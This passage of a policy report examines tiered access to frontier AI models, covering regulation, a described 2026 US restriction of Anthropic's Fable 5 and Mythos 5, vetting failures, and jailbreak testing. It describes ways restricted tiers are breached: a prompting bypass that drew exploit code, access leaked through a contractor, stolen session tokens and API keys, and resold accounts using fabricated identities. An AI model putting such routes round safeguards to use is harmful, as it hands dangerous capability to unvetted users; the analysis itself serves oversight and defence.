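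Some members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a statute. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told reporters that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". That openness would let a company with several tiers find out which version the government meant to test.

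### The companies' own categories

Developers distinguished capability from safeguards in their safety policies before governments did much about access tiers. The thresholds in these policies typically describe what a model can do. Pistillo quotes one of Anthropic's, the ability "to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". A filter that stopped customers from asking for such work would not change whether the model could do it.

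In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities on model versions without the safety training that could hide them, because thieves might steal the weights and users might find jailbreaks. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate. The policy allowed a version with reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and secure access, gave equivalent assurance.

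The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar structure, with one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A model rated High needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needed them during development. The framework accepted restricting access to trustworthy users as one way to reduce the risk, so a vetted tier did not need the same refusals as the public tier. OpenAI went further in 2026 by rating GPT‑5.6 Sol and its cyber variant separately.

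These policies resemble the European approach more than the American order, since safeguards affect what the company may do with a model but not the model's rating. Their weakness is that the company rates the model itself, judges whether its own vetting is equivalent to a classifier, and can rewrite the policy.

The table shows how each set of rules would treat the example company.

| Rules | What puts the model in the category | Do safeguards change the category? | Does access for thirty vetted firms count as release? |
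|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision based on capability and reach | No, but they count toward the duty to reduce risk | Yes, if the company supplies even one of them in the EU commercially |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations | No | Yes, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmarks and a decision by the NSA director | Not specified | Yes; the voluntary government review comes first |
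| August framework, as reported | Closed model, state-of-the-art abilities, national security risk | Not specified; officials prefer nearly finished models | Unclear |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, 2025 versions | The company's own tests of dangerous capabilities | No, but they decide whether the company may deploy | Yes, but vetting and other controls can replace some safeguards |

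## What happened in June 2026, when the US restricted two versions of one model?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version of an Anthropic model released three days earlier. Officials acted after a report that researchers had gotten past the safeguards of the public version, Claude Fable 5, but the order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The case offers rare evidence of which version officials consider when they have to act, although they published very little of their reasoning.

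### From launch to shutdown

The vetted tier was causing friction before Fable's launch. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic showed the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, that would get its earlier hacking model, Mythos Preview. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) takes this account from the Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The additions included SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier that officials suspected of having ties to China, which the company denies. Anthropic cut the carrier off immediately at the White House's request, and according to Tom's Hardware, nobody threatened export controls at that point.

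Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable and found a way of prompting it that got around its safeguards. Fable then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

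Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

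### The government's case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users could do with them. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that the rule he cited concerns a defined set of countries, but he applied it to foreign nationals from every country.

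Officials told reporters more, though anonymously. One told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken "Mythos" and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The jailbreak claim is odd if taken literally, because nobody needs a jailbreak to get hacking help from a version with its cyber safeguards lifted. The official probably meant Fable, or used "Mythos" to mean the model underneath both versions. An official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

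Part of the complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that the company had dismissed the bypass as isolated, and that the restrictions would not have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest on-the-record account at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that the letter had not needed review by other agencies. The government has not published the evaluation.

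A bypass can matter even if its output is harmless, because it shows that the filters can fail. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anyone who found one for Fable would have something close to Mythos, without any vetting. This may explain why a minor result alarmed officials, though they have not made the argument themselves.

### The reply from Anthropic and security experts

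In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, Anthropic said the bypass had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

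Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested its claim. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, so by that measure the bypass gave no uplift.

These tests come from a company defending itself, but outsiders came to similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

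The tests do not address the worry that a small hole in the filters might lead to a larger one. Anthropic's answer is to set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them reaches harmless material first. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says Amazon's technique got only into the margin. The argument is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic having drawn the margin in the right place.

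Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse course. It had over 40 signatures on June 14 and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer of the National Security Agency. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it, and that GPT‑5.5, Anthropic's older models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed the White House. The second claim slightly weakens the first, because defenders lost less if other models could replace Fable. But the order also took away Mythos, which Stamos did not think other models could replace.

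In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said Fable could write a "proof of concept", code demonstrating that a flaw is real, but only the Mythos models could turn such code into a fully autonomous attack. Proofs of concept help attackers, but security teams also use them to understand and fix flaws. He said nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming to have done so. If he is right, the bypass did not give Fable the capabilities of Mythos, and a large gap remained between the two tiers throughout the incident that led officials to restrict both.

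Lawyers also objected that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a prompt into Fable receives an answer, not the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce has usually limited the term "release" to things like source code and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The case for applying export law is strongest for the weights, which both tiers share.

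### The vetted version returns first

On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex to a new letter. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Fable stayed under the original controls. Lutnick justified the release by saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic had deliberately lifted the model's cyber safeguards, so he presumably meant control over who used it.

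According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption covered foreign employees of the approved organizations and of Anthropic. The June 12 directive had restricted access solely by nationality, which no longer mattered inside an approved organization. A French engineer at an approved American utility could use the less restricted version, while an American programmer at home could use neither version, even though the directive had never barred Americans. All the approved organizations were American. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original ban had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, who now had to wait.

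Lutnick lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable went back online the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding, much as Moussouris had predicted when she wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The fix probably did not remove much danger, because Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities.

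Anthropic also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also promised government testers early access to new models and, separately, to their safeguards. It began working with Amazon and others to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, found no criteria in his letter for reimposing them, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

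### GPT‑5.6 Sol, held back before launch

Meanwhile, the government asked a second company, OpenAI, to restrict GPT‑5.6. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. Nobody had reported a jailbreak, and the government had not sent an export control letter. However, Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

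The restriction covered the whole family. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, only approved organizations could use the standard versions or the versions with relaxed safeguards. This included the mid-range model, Terra, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as competitive with GPT‑5.5, already on public sale. It is hard to see what risk Terra added to whatever officials feared from Sol, the flagship. Perhaps they reviewed the release as one package.

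For thirteen days, the version of Sol with full safeguards had about as few users as a vetted tier normally does. OpenAI went along with the arrangement but said it should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. The Decoder reported that Commerce approved the public launch after CAISI ran more tests. The models went on general release on July 9.

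### Which rule did the government follow?

The June 12 letter does not seem to follow the least-restricted-tier rule, although officials talked about a bar that "Mythos" had set and restricted Fable along with it. Under that rule, a jailbreak is irrelevant. Mythos 5 could write exploits from its first day, so officials following the rule could have acted on June 9 without waiting for Amazon. They could also have restricted Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic said that the directive did not affect its other models, apparently including Mythos Preview, which Stamos put in the same class as Mythos 5.

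The reported pressure from the National Security Agency complicates this. If the agency wanted controls before Fable came out, some officials were already worried about the vetted tier, and Amazon's report may only have given them an opportunity to act. But the Post's account relies on anonymous sources. It also makes Amazon's warning look less decisive, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.

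The public-tier rule better explains the timing and why Mythos was restricted along with Fable, since under that rule the public version's result applies to both. But the rule judges the public version with its safeguards working, and officials were reacting to a failure of those safeguards. A regulator could amend the rule to count whatever a determined user can get out of the public tier, but if Anthropic's tests are right, Opus 4.8 could already do everything users got out of it here. Neither version of the rule accounts for what happened on June 26, when the vetted model returned and the public one stayed banned.

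On June 12, Lutnick imposed one condition on both versions, which does not fit a split designation. The decision of June 26 fits one better, because Mythos could be offered again to a list of approved users while Fable apparently had to wait for a better filter. The government seems to have started with a single restriction and moved toward separate treatment as it negotiated, although the commitments of June 30 covered the company's models generally. Another possible explanation is that Lutnick released Mythos first because the paperwork was easier. Export licensing works recipient by recipient, and he could list a hundred-odd organizations in an annex but not Fable's users, whom Anthropic numbered in the hundreds of millions.

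The unpublished evaluation would settle some of this. Kessler spoke of the risks of "the model" without saying whether the testers had evaluated Fable or Mythos, or which safeguards were running. If they had judged Mythos too dangerous for foreign users regardless of Fable, that would point to the least-restricted-tier rule. If their concern was how easily the public could get past Fable's filters, that would point to the public tier. It is also unclear why Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to attribute his decision entirely to the new classifier.

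In August a group of US senators objected to this secrecy on commercial grounds. They wrote that developers and customers will plan around the risk that officials may limit a model to approved users "based on non-public requirements", and that some may delay releases or avoid building on American models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

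## How well do vetting and safeguards keep the tiers apart?

The June dispute was about public users getting past Fable's filters. The boundary between tiers can also fail when someone the developer never approved gets into the permissive version. Researchers can test the filters in advance and count the hours they spend trying to get past them. Testing whether an approved engineer will lend out a password is much harder, so the evidence on vetting consists mostly of incidents.

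### What an applicant has to show

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI states its principle as "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting". An individual who wants Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two vetted tiers, needs a paid plan and must pass an identity check run by an outside firm, Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, bank-style know-your-customer checks, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer the program in every region. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed check.

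The applicant also needs a hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy off it. A thief who tricks the user into typing a password on a fake website still can't log in without the device. OpenAI phased in this rule. In May, it set a June 1 deadline for stronger account security, but only for individuals using its most capable and permissive models. Biometric Update gives September 1 as the date for individual members in general, and OpenAI's current help page gives October 1 for existing users. The program began in February, so some approved individuals could presumably log in with weaker protection for more than half a year.

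Organizations have a separate process, which in May let them simply attest that their own login system resisted phishing. GPT‑6 Cyber has tighter controls, because customers can reach it only from approved network addresses. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of traffic to both Mythos and Fable, which lets it look for misuse by people it has already approved.

Some limits stay in place after approval. In the spring, OpenAI still blocked approved users of GPT‑5.5 from using it to steal credentials, deploy malware, or exploit other people's systems. At the most permissive level, OpenAI relied more on customers' promises to follow its rules, which allow Daybreak customers to target only systems that they own or have permission to test. A model can't easily check this. In the example OpenAI published in May, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built an attack on a live web address, and the exchange includes no question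 about who owned it. OpenAI may have settled that when it approved the account, but that would offer no protection if someone else used the account.

### The Mythos Preview leak

The best-documented breach of a restricted tier involved Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source was anonymous, but screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

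Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where the model was located, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity went further.

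Nobody in the group seems to have fooled an identity check. Anthropic had chosen the companies in Project Glasswing carefully, but people could also reach the model through an outside firm's systems, which customer vetting did not protect.

AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), which summarizes a story in The Verge, reports that the group had Mythos for two weeks before losing access. That is roughly when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic may have learned of the group from the press. The group reportedly avoided hacking, so monitoring for cyberattacks would have found little, and detecting an unfamiliar user who asks harmless questions is a different problem.

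David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access. A hypothetical example shows why access can still leak from a program that vets every member well. If 3,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 95%. Anthropic's later caps of 75 or 25 users per organization help by limiting how many people have access.

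Lindner also said that if a random forum had gotten in, China already had too. That doesn't follow, because the forum's members included a contractor, though a government could recruit one too. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it would have gotten in, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the export controls. The source may have meant SK Telecom, the carrier that Anthropic approved and then cut off. If so, nobody broke in, and officials and Anthropic disagreed about whom to trust.

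Security specialists had anticipated such leaks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops held in late 2025 to list seven categories of risk in letting outside evaluators use closed models. These include stolen credentials, accidental exposure, and access that persists after it should have ended. They recommend giving each person the least access the work requires, for a limited time, and designing controls on the assumption that an intruder is already inside. Their study covers evaluators, but the advice seems to apply to customers and contractors too.

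### Stolen logins

A hardware key protects the login. After that, the website usually gives the user's browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies the token can continue the session without a password or a key, unless the provider has tied the token to one device or made it expire quickly.

Criminals collect these tokens in bulk with infostealers, programs that copy saved credentials from infected computers. Chavanne (2026) reports in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* that the login company Okta analyzed a 7-gigabyte collection posted on Telegram. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of tokens that still worked, along with several dozen saved API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The affected services included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Okta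 warned against comparing the companies because many of the tokens were for general logins that also open services unrelated to AI.

API keys are a particular weakness for vetted tiers. Under OpenAI's current rules, software gets Daybreak access by using a key from a project in which the customer has turned Daybreak on. Someone who stole that key could presumably get fewer refusals without passing the identity check. The list of approved network addresses for GPT‑6 Cyber is a good defense because a stolen key doesn't work from any other address, but a thief who controls a computer inside the customer's network could still get around it.

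The trade in stolen access to ordinary accounts is large. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a warning from Google and its security firm Mandiant that hijackers had in some cases run up more than $100,000 in charges on a company's account in one day. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. So attackers already use other people's accounts for the kind of work that the vetted tiers make easier.

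None of these reports identifies a stolen login for Mythos or Daybreak Red. Far fewer of these logins exist, and many belong to security professionals, who are presumably harder to steal from. But anyone who stole one would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Resold accounts and fake identities

Identity checks have a poor record in China, where Anthropic does not allow its models to be used. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude there, sometimes at a tenth of the official price. Each reseller runs a server abroad that forwards customers' requests from a pool of accounts, so Anthropic sees the reseller's address instead of the customer's. When Anthropic bans an account, the suppliers can replace it within hours. In February 2026, Anthropic reported one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent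 accounts.

In April Anthropic began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian writes that some suppliers respond by using AI to produce false documents and faces, while others recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check. She relies partly on informal conversations, so it is hard to know how common either practice is. But the checks did not close the market. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes Chinese social media filling with impressions of Fable 5 as soon as it came out.

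This concerns the public tier, and a vetted tier is harder to enter this way. Inventing a security company with a plausible history takes more work than paying a stranger a little money to sit for a selfie. The lower vetted tiers, Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access, seem more vulnerable because they accept individuals.

Resellers' claims are also not fully reliable. Qian cites an audit of 17 of these services by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, who found that many secretly substituted other models. Models sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. A buyer who pays for "Mythos" on such a market may well get a much weaker model.

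### Nobody has published the error rate

OpenAI's verification has had at least one significant fault. On its help page, the company apologizes and says it corrected a technical issue in the process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI described the people affected as "a limited set". One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had been approved for more than a month, reapplied as instructed, and were then found ineligible.

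The fault may have let in people who had never properly passed vetting, in which case some of them had reduced refusals for weeks, or it may have damaged the records of people who had passed, harming legitimate defenders. OpenAI has not said which happened. The user's story is consistent with both explanations, because OpenAI reviewed the new applications under its current rules, which may be stricter.

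Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many approved accounts it has closed for misuse, or how much misuse it later traced to people who passed vetting. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how often vetting fails. Even with them, a low number of closed accounts could mean either that users were honest or that monitoring was weak.

### Attempts to jailbreak Fable 5

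More numbers are available for the public tier. Anthropic described five tests of the cyber safeguards when it launched Fable 5 in June.

| Test | Who did the testing | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Anthropic | Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Fable made no progress |
| Automated attacker | Anthropic | A program pursued a short hacking task for 400 turns, restarting or rewinding when blocked | Fable resisted better than earlier public models |
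| Bug bounty | Outside researchers | More than 1,000 hours of attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| Long tasks | Outside red teams, including the UK AI Security Institute | A universal jailbreak for long tasks that the model carries out step by step | None found, but the institute made progress towards one |
| Public techniques | An unnamed partner | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques | Fable complied with none |

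Outsiders ran three of the five tests, but all five results come from Anthropic's own announcement. The first test shows only that the filters detect an undisguised request. The last test is more useful than it looks, because many people who want to misuse a model will copy a technique from the internet and give up when it fails. But it is a poor guide to how the safeguards would hold up against someone who invents a new technique or spreads an attack over a long conversation, and a developer can prepare for techniques that are already public.

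The UK institute's result is the most worrying of the five. The institute, a government body with no product to sell, made progress in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window", while the bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Hours are therefore a rough measure of effort, and a few very skilled people may matter more than a crowd. Anthropic did not say how long the window was or how far the institute got.

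A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreaks can't show that they are out of reach. Suppose that testers find them at a constant average rate. If they find none in 1,000 hours, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. (This "rule of three" comes from solving e^(−1000r) = 0.05 for the rate r.) Fable had hundreds of millions of users. If one in a million of 200 million users spent ten hours trying, that would be 2,000 hours, twice the minimum that Anthropic reported for the bounty. Most of those people would be less skilled than bounty hunters, and Anthropic would ban some of them, so the comparison probably overstates the danger. Anthropic doesn't claim that the bounty rules out universal jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

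Soon after the launch, people claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak, which Anthropic said was not a real one. The Amazon report followed. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that the reported bypasses were minor. It also opened a program for people to submit new bypasses on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws.

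These results apply to the filters Anthropic was running in June. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, so its safeguards have to stop a user later in the same line of work. The results also do not transfer to OpenAI's GPT‑6 models, which have different weights and filters. In OpenAI's August measurement, GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced cyber requests, but the measurement does not show how many hours a determined person would need to raise that figure.

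A successful jailbreak of Fable would also give a user more of the restricted model's abilities than a jailbreak of GPT‑5.6 Sol would. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a user who got past every safeguard on Fable would have the full abilities of Mythos. A user who did the same to Sol would have a fully compliant Sol, but without the extra training that went into GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.

### A scale for jailbreaks

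Anthropic and its critics could argue about whether something was a "real" jailbreak because the word covers everything from a harmless trick to the loss of all safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes two levels below a universal jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filters should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior. In July, Anthropic also published a list of the harms that Fable's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the list sorts cyber requests into those Fable should allow, monitor or block. Such a list helps settle these arguments, because getting Fable to do something on the "allow" list is not a bypass.

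Anthropic is developing a draft severity scale for AI jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The first two of the scale's four criteria measure what an attacker gets, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

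| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker or widely available tools can do the same thing | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
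| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. A universal jailbreak would score high on breadth by definition, but it might score low on the last two criteria if only an expert team could find it and each use took days. Officials would have some time to respond in that case, but very little if the same technique appeared on social media as a single prompt to copy.

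### Measuring the distance between tiers

A regulator could adapt the scale to measure how far apart two tiers are. The simplest way is to give the same hacking tests to three versions: the public tier with its safeguards working, the public tier after a jailbreak, and the vetted tier. If their scores are P, J and V, the jailbreak closes (J − P) / (V − P) of the gap between the tiers. For example, if the public tier solves 20 of 100 problems, the jailbroken version 35 and the vetted tier 80, the jailbreak closes 15/60 of the gap, or a quarter.

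The capability gain in Anthropic's draft is a different measure, which compares a jailbreak with any widely available tool. If a free model also solved 35 problems, the jailbreak would give the attacker almost nothing new, but it would still have closed a quarter of the gap between the public and vetted versions. Capability gain is better for judging harm, while the share of the gap closed is better for judging whether the two versions are still different products, which a regulator needs to know before giving them different rules.

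Both measures cover only jailbreaks that someone has found and reported. A model with no serious entries may be robust, or skilled people may not have tried very hard to break it. The scores can also change when the model hasn't. Discoverability can go from low to high as soon as someone posts a technique, and capability gain falls whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Under the current draft, it seems a developer could score jailbreaks of its own product. Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect.

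Anthropic designed these criteria for jailbreaks, but they can also apply to a stolen account. A working Mythos login immediately gives its holder the same access as an approved user. It covers nearly every task in the field and needs no clever prompting, so only a universal jailbreak of Fable would match it. But only the holder can use the login, and Anthropic can cancel it as soon as it notices the theft, whereas any user can use a published jailbreak until the developer changes the filters.

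## Which tier produces most of a model's risk?

An AI model's risk can be measured by its worst case or by its expected harm. The worst case is the most harm that any one user could do. Expected harm is the average harm in a year over all users, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A fuel tanker can do more damage in one crash than a car can, but cars kill far more people because there are so many of them. Similarly, the claim that a model is as dangerous as its most permissive version is right about the worst case but may be badly wrong about expected harm.

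A model's worst case is the greatest harm someone could do through any of its tiers, so the least-restricted tier normally sets it. If one user of the public tier could do $10 million of damage and one user of the vetted tier could do $1 billion, the worst case is $1 billion, however few vetted users there are and however carefully the developer chose them. But Fable and Mythos share their weights, so their worst cases are nearly the same if they include what people could do after a universal jailbreak.

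Expected harm is a sum, so a tier in which each user can do little may still contribute the most.

### Adding up the tiers

For each tier, multiply the number of users (N), the share who are malicious or whose accounts someone else controls (m), the chance that such a user obtains the dangerous capability (c), the chance that nobody stops them in time (u), and the harm from one harmful use (H). Then add the tiers together:

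Expected harm = sum over all tiers of N × m × c × u × H

The chance c is lower than the chance of getting past a filter, because a bypass may unlock only routine defensive work. Anthropic says this was true of Amazon's bypass in June.

The numbers in this example are invented. Assume that each malicious user makes one serious attempt a year and that every harmful use does the same damage.

| | Public tier | Vetted tier |
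|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Malicious or compromised | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Obtain the capability | 0.1% | 100% |
| Not stopped in time | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful uses per year | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the public tier, one of 1,000 malicious users gets the capability, and that user has an even chance of being stopped. In the vetted tier, all ten bad accounts have the capability, and one of them is not stopped. The vetted tier therefore causes twice as much expected harm, though it has one ten-thousandth as many users.

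This result depends heavily on c, the share of malicious public users who get past the safeguards. If there are 1,000 malicious public users and half of those who get past the safeguards go unstopped, the public tier produces 500 × c harmful uses a year. That equals the vetted tier's 1.0 when c is 0.2%. If c is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the public tier produces more harmful uses than the vetted tier.

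The size of the vetted tier matters just as much. If the developer cuts it from 10,000 users to 100 and nothing else changes, the tier produces 0.01 harmful uses a year, a fiftieth of the public tier's figure. But the share of compromised accounts would probably rise, because attackers choose their targets. A foreign intelligence service that wants access will target the 100 accounts that remain. If it always manages to take over one of them, the compromised share rises to 1 in 100 and the tier produces 0.1 harmful uses a year, which is ten times as many but still fewer than the public tier produces.

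### Where real numbers could come from

There is some evidence on the share of users who are malicious. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Among 100 million users, that would be about 1 in 120,000, close to the invented figure. But 832 is a minimum count of malicious accounts, since it covers only a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, and the company can't ban accounts it hasn't noticed. One criminal may also hold many accounts, so the number of people behind the 832 could be smaller.

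Most of the misuse that Anthropic has documented came through widely available models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is weak evidence that risk rises with the number of users, because Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, Mythos had few users, and monitoring is most likely to miss users such as a skilled intruder in a vetted account.

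A developer's list of access tiers can be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models, out of a February risk report. The platforms ran without biological classifiers. When Anthropic included them, it raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

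### How much does unrestricted access help?

The example assumes that every malicious user in the vetted tier obtains the capability. That may be roughly right for hacking, where the model can do much of the work itself, but a user who wants a biological weapon still has to make something in a laboratory, even with an unfiltered model.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

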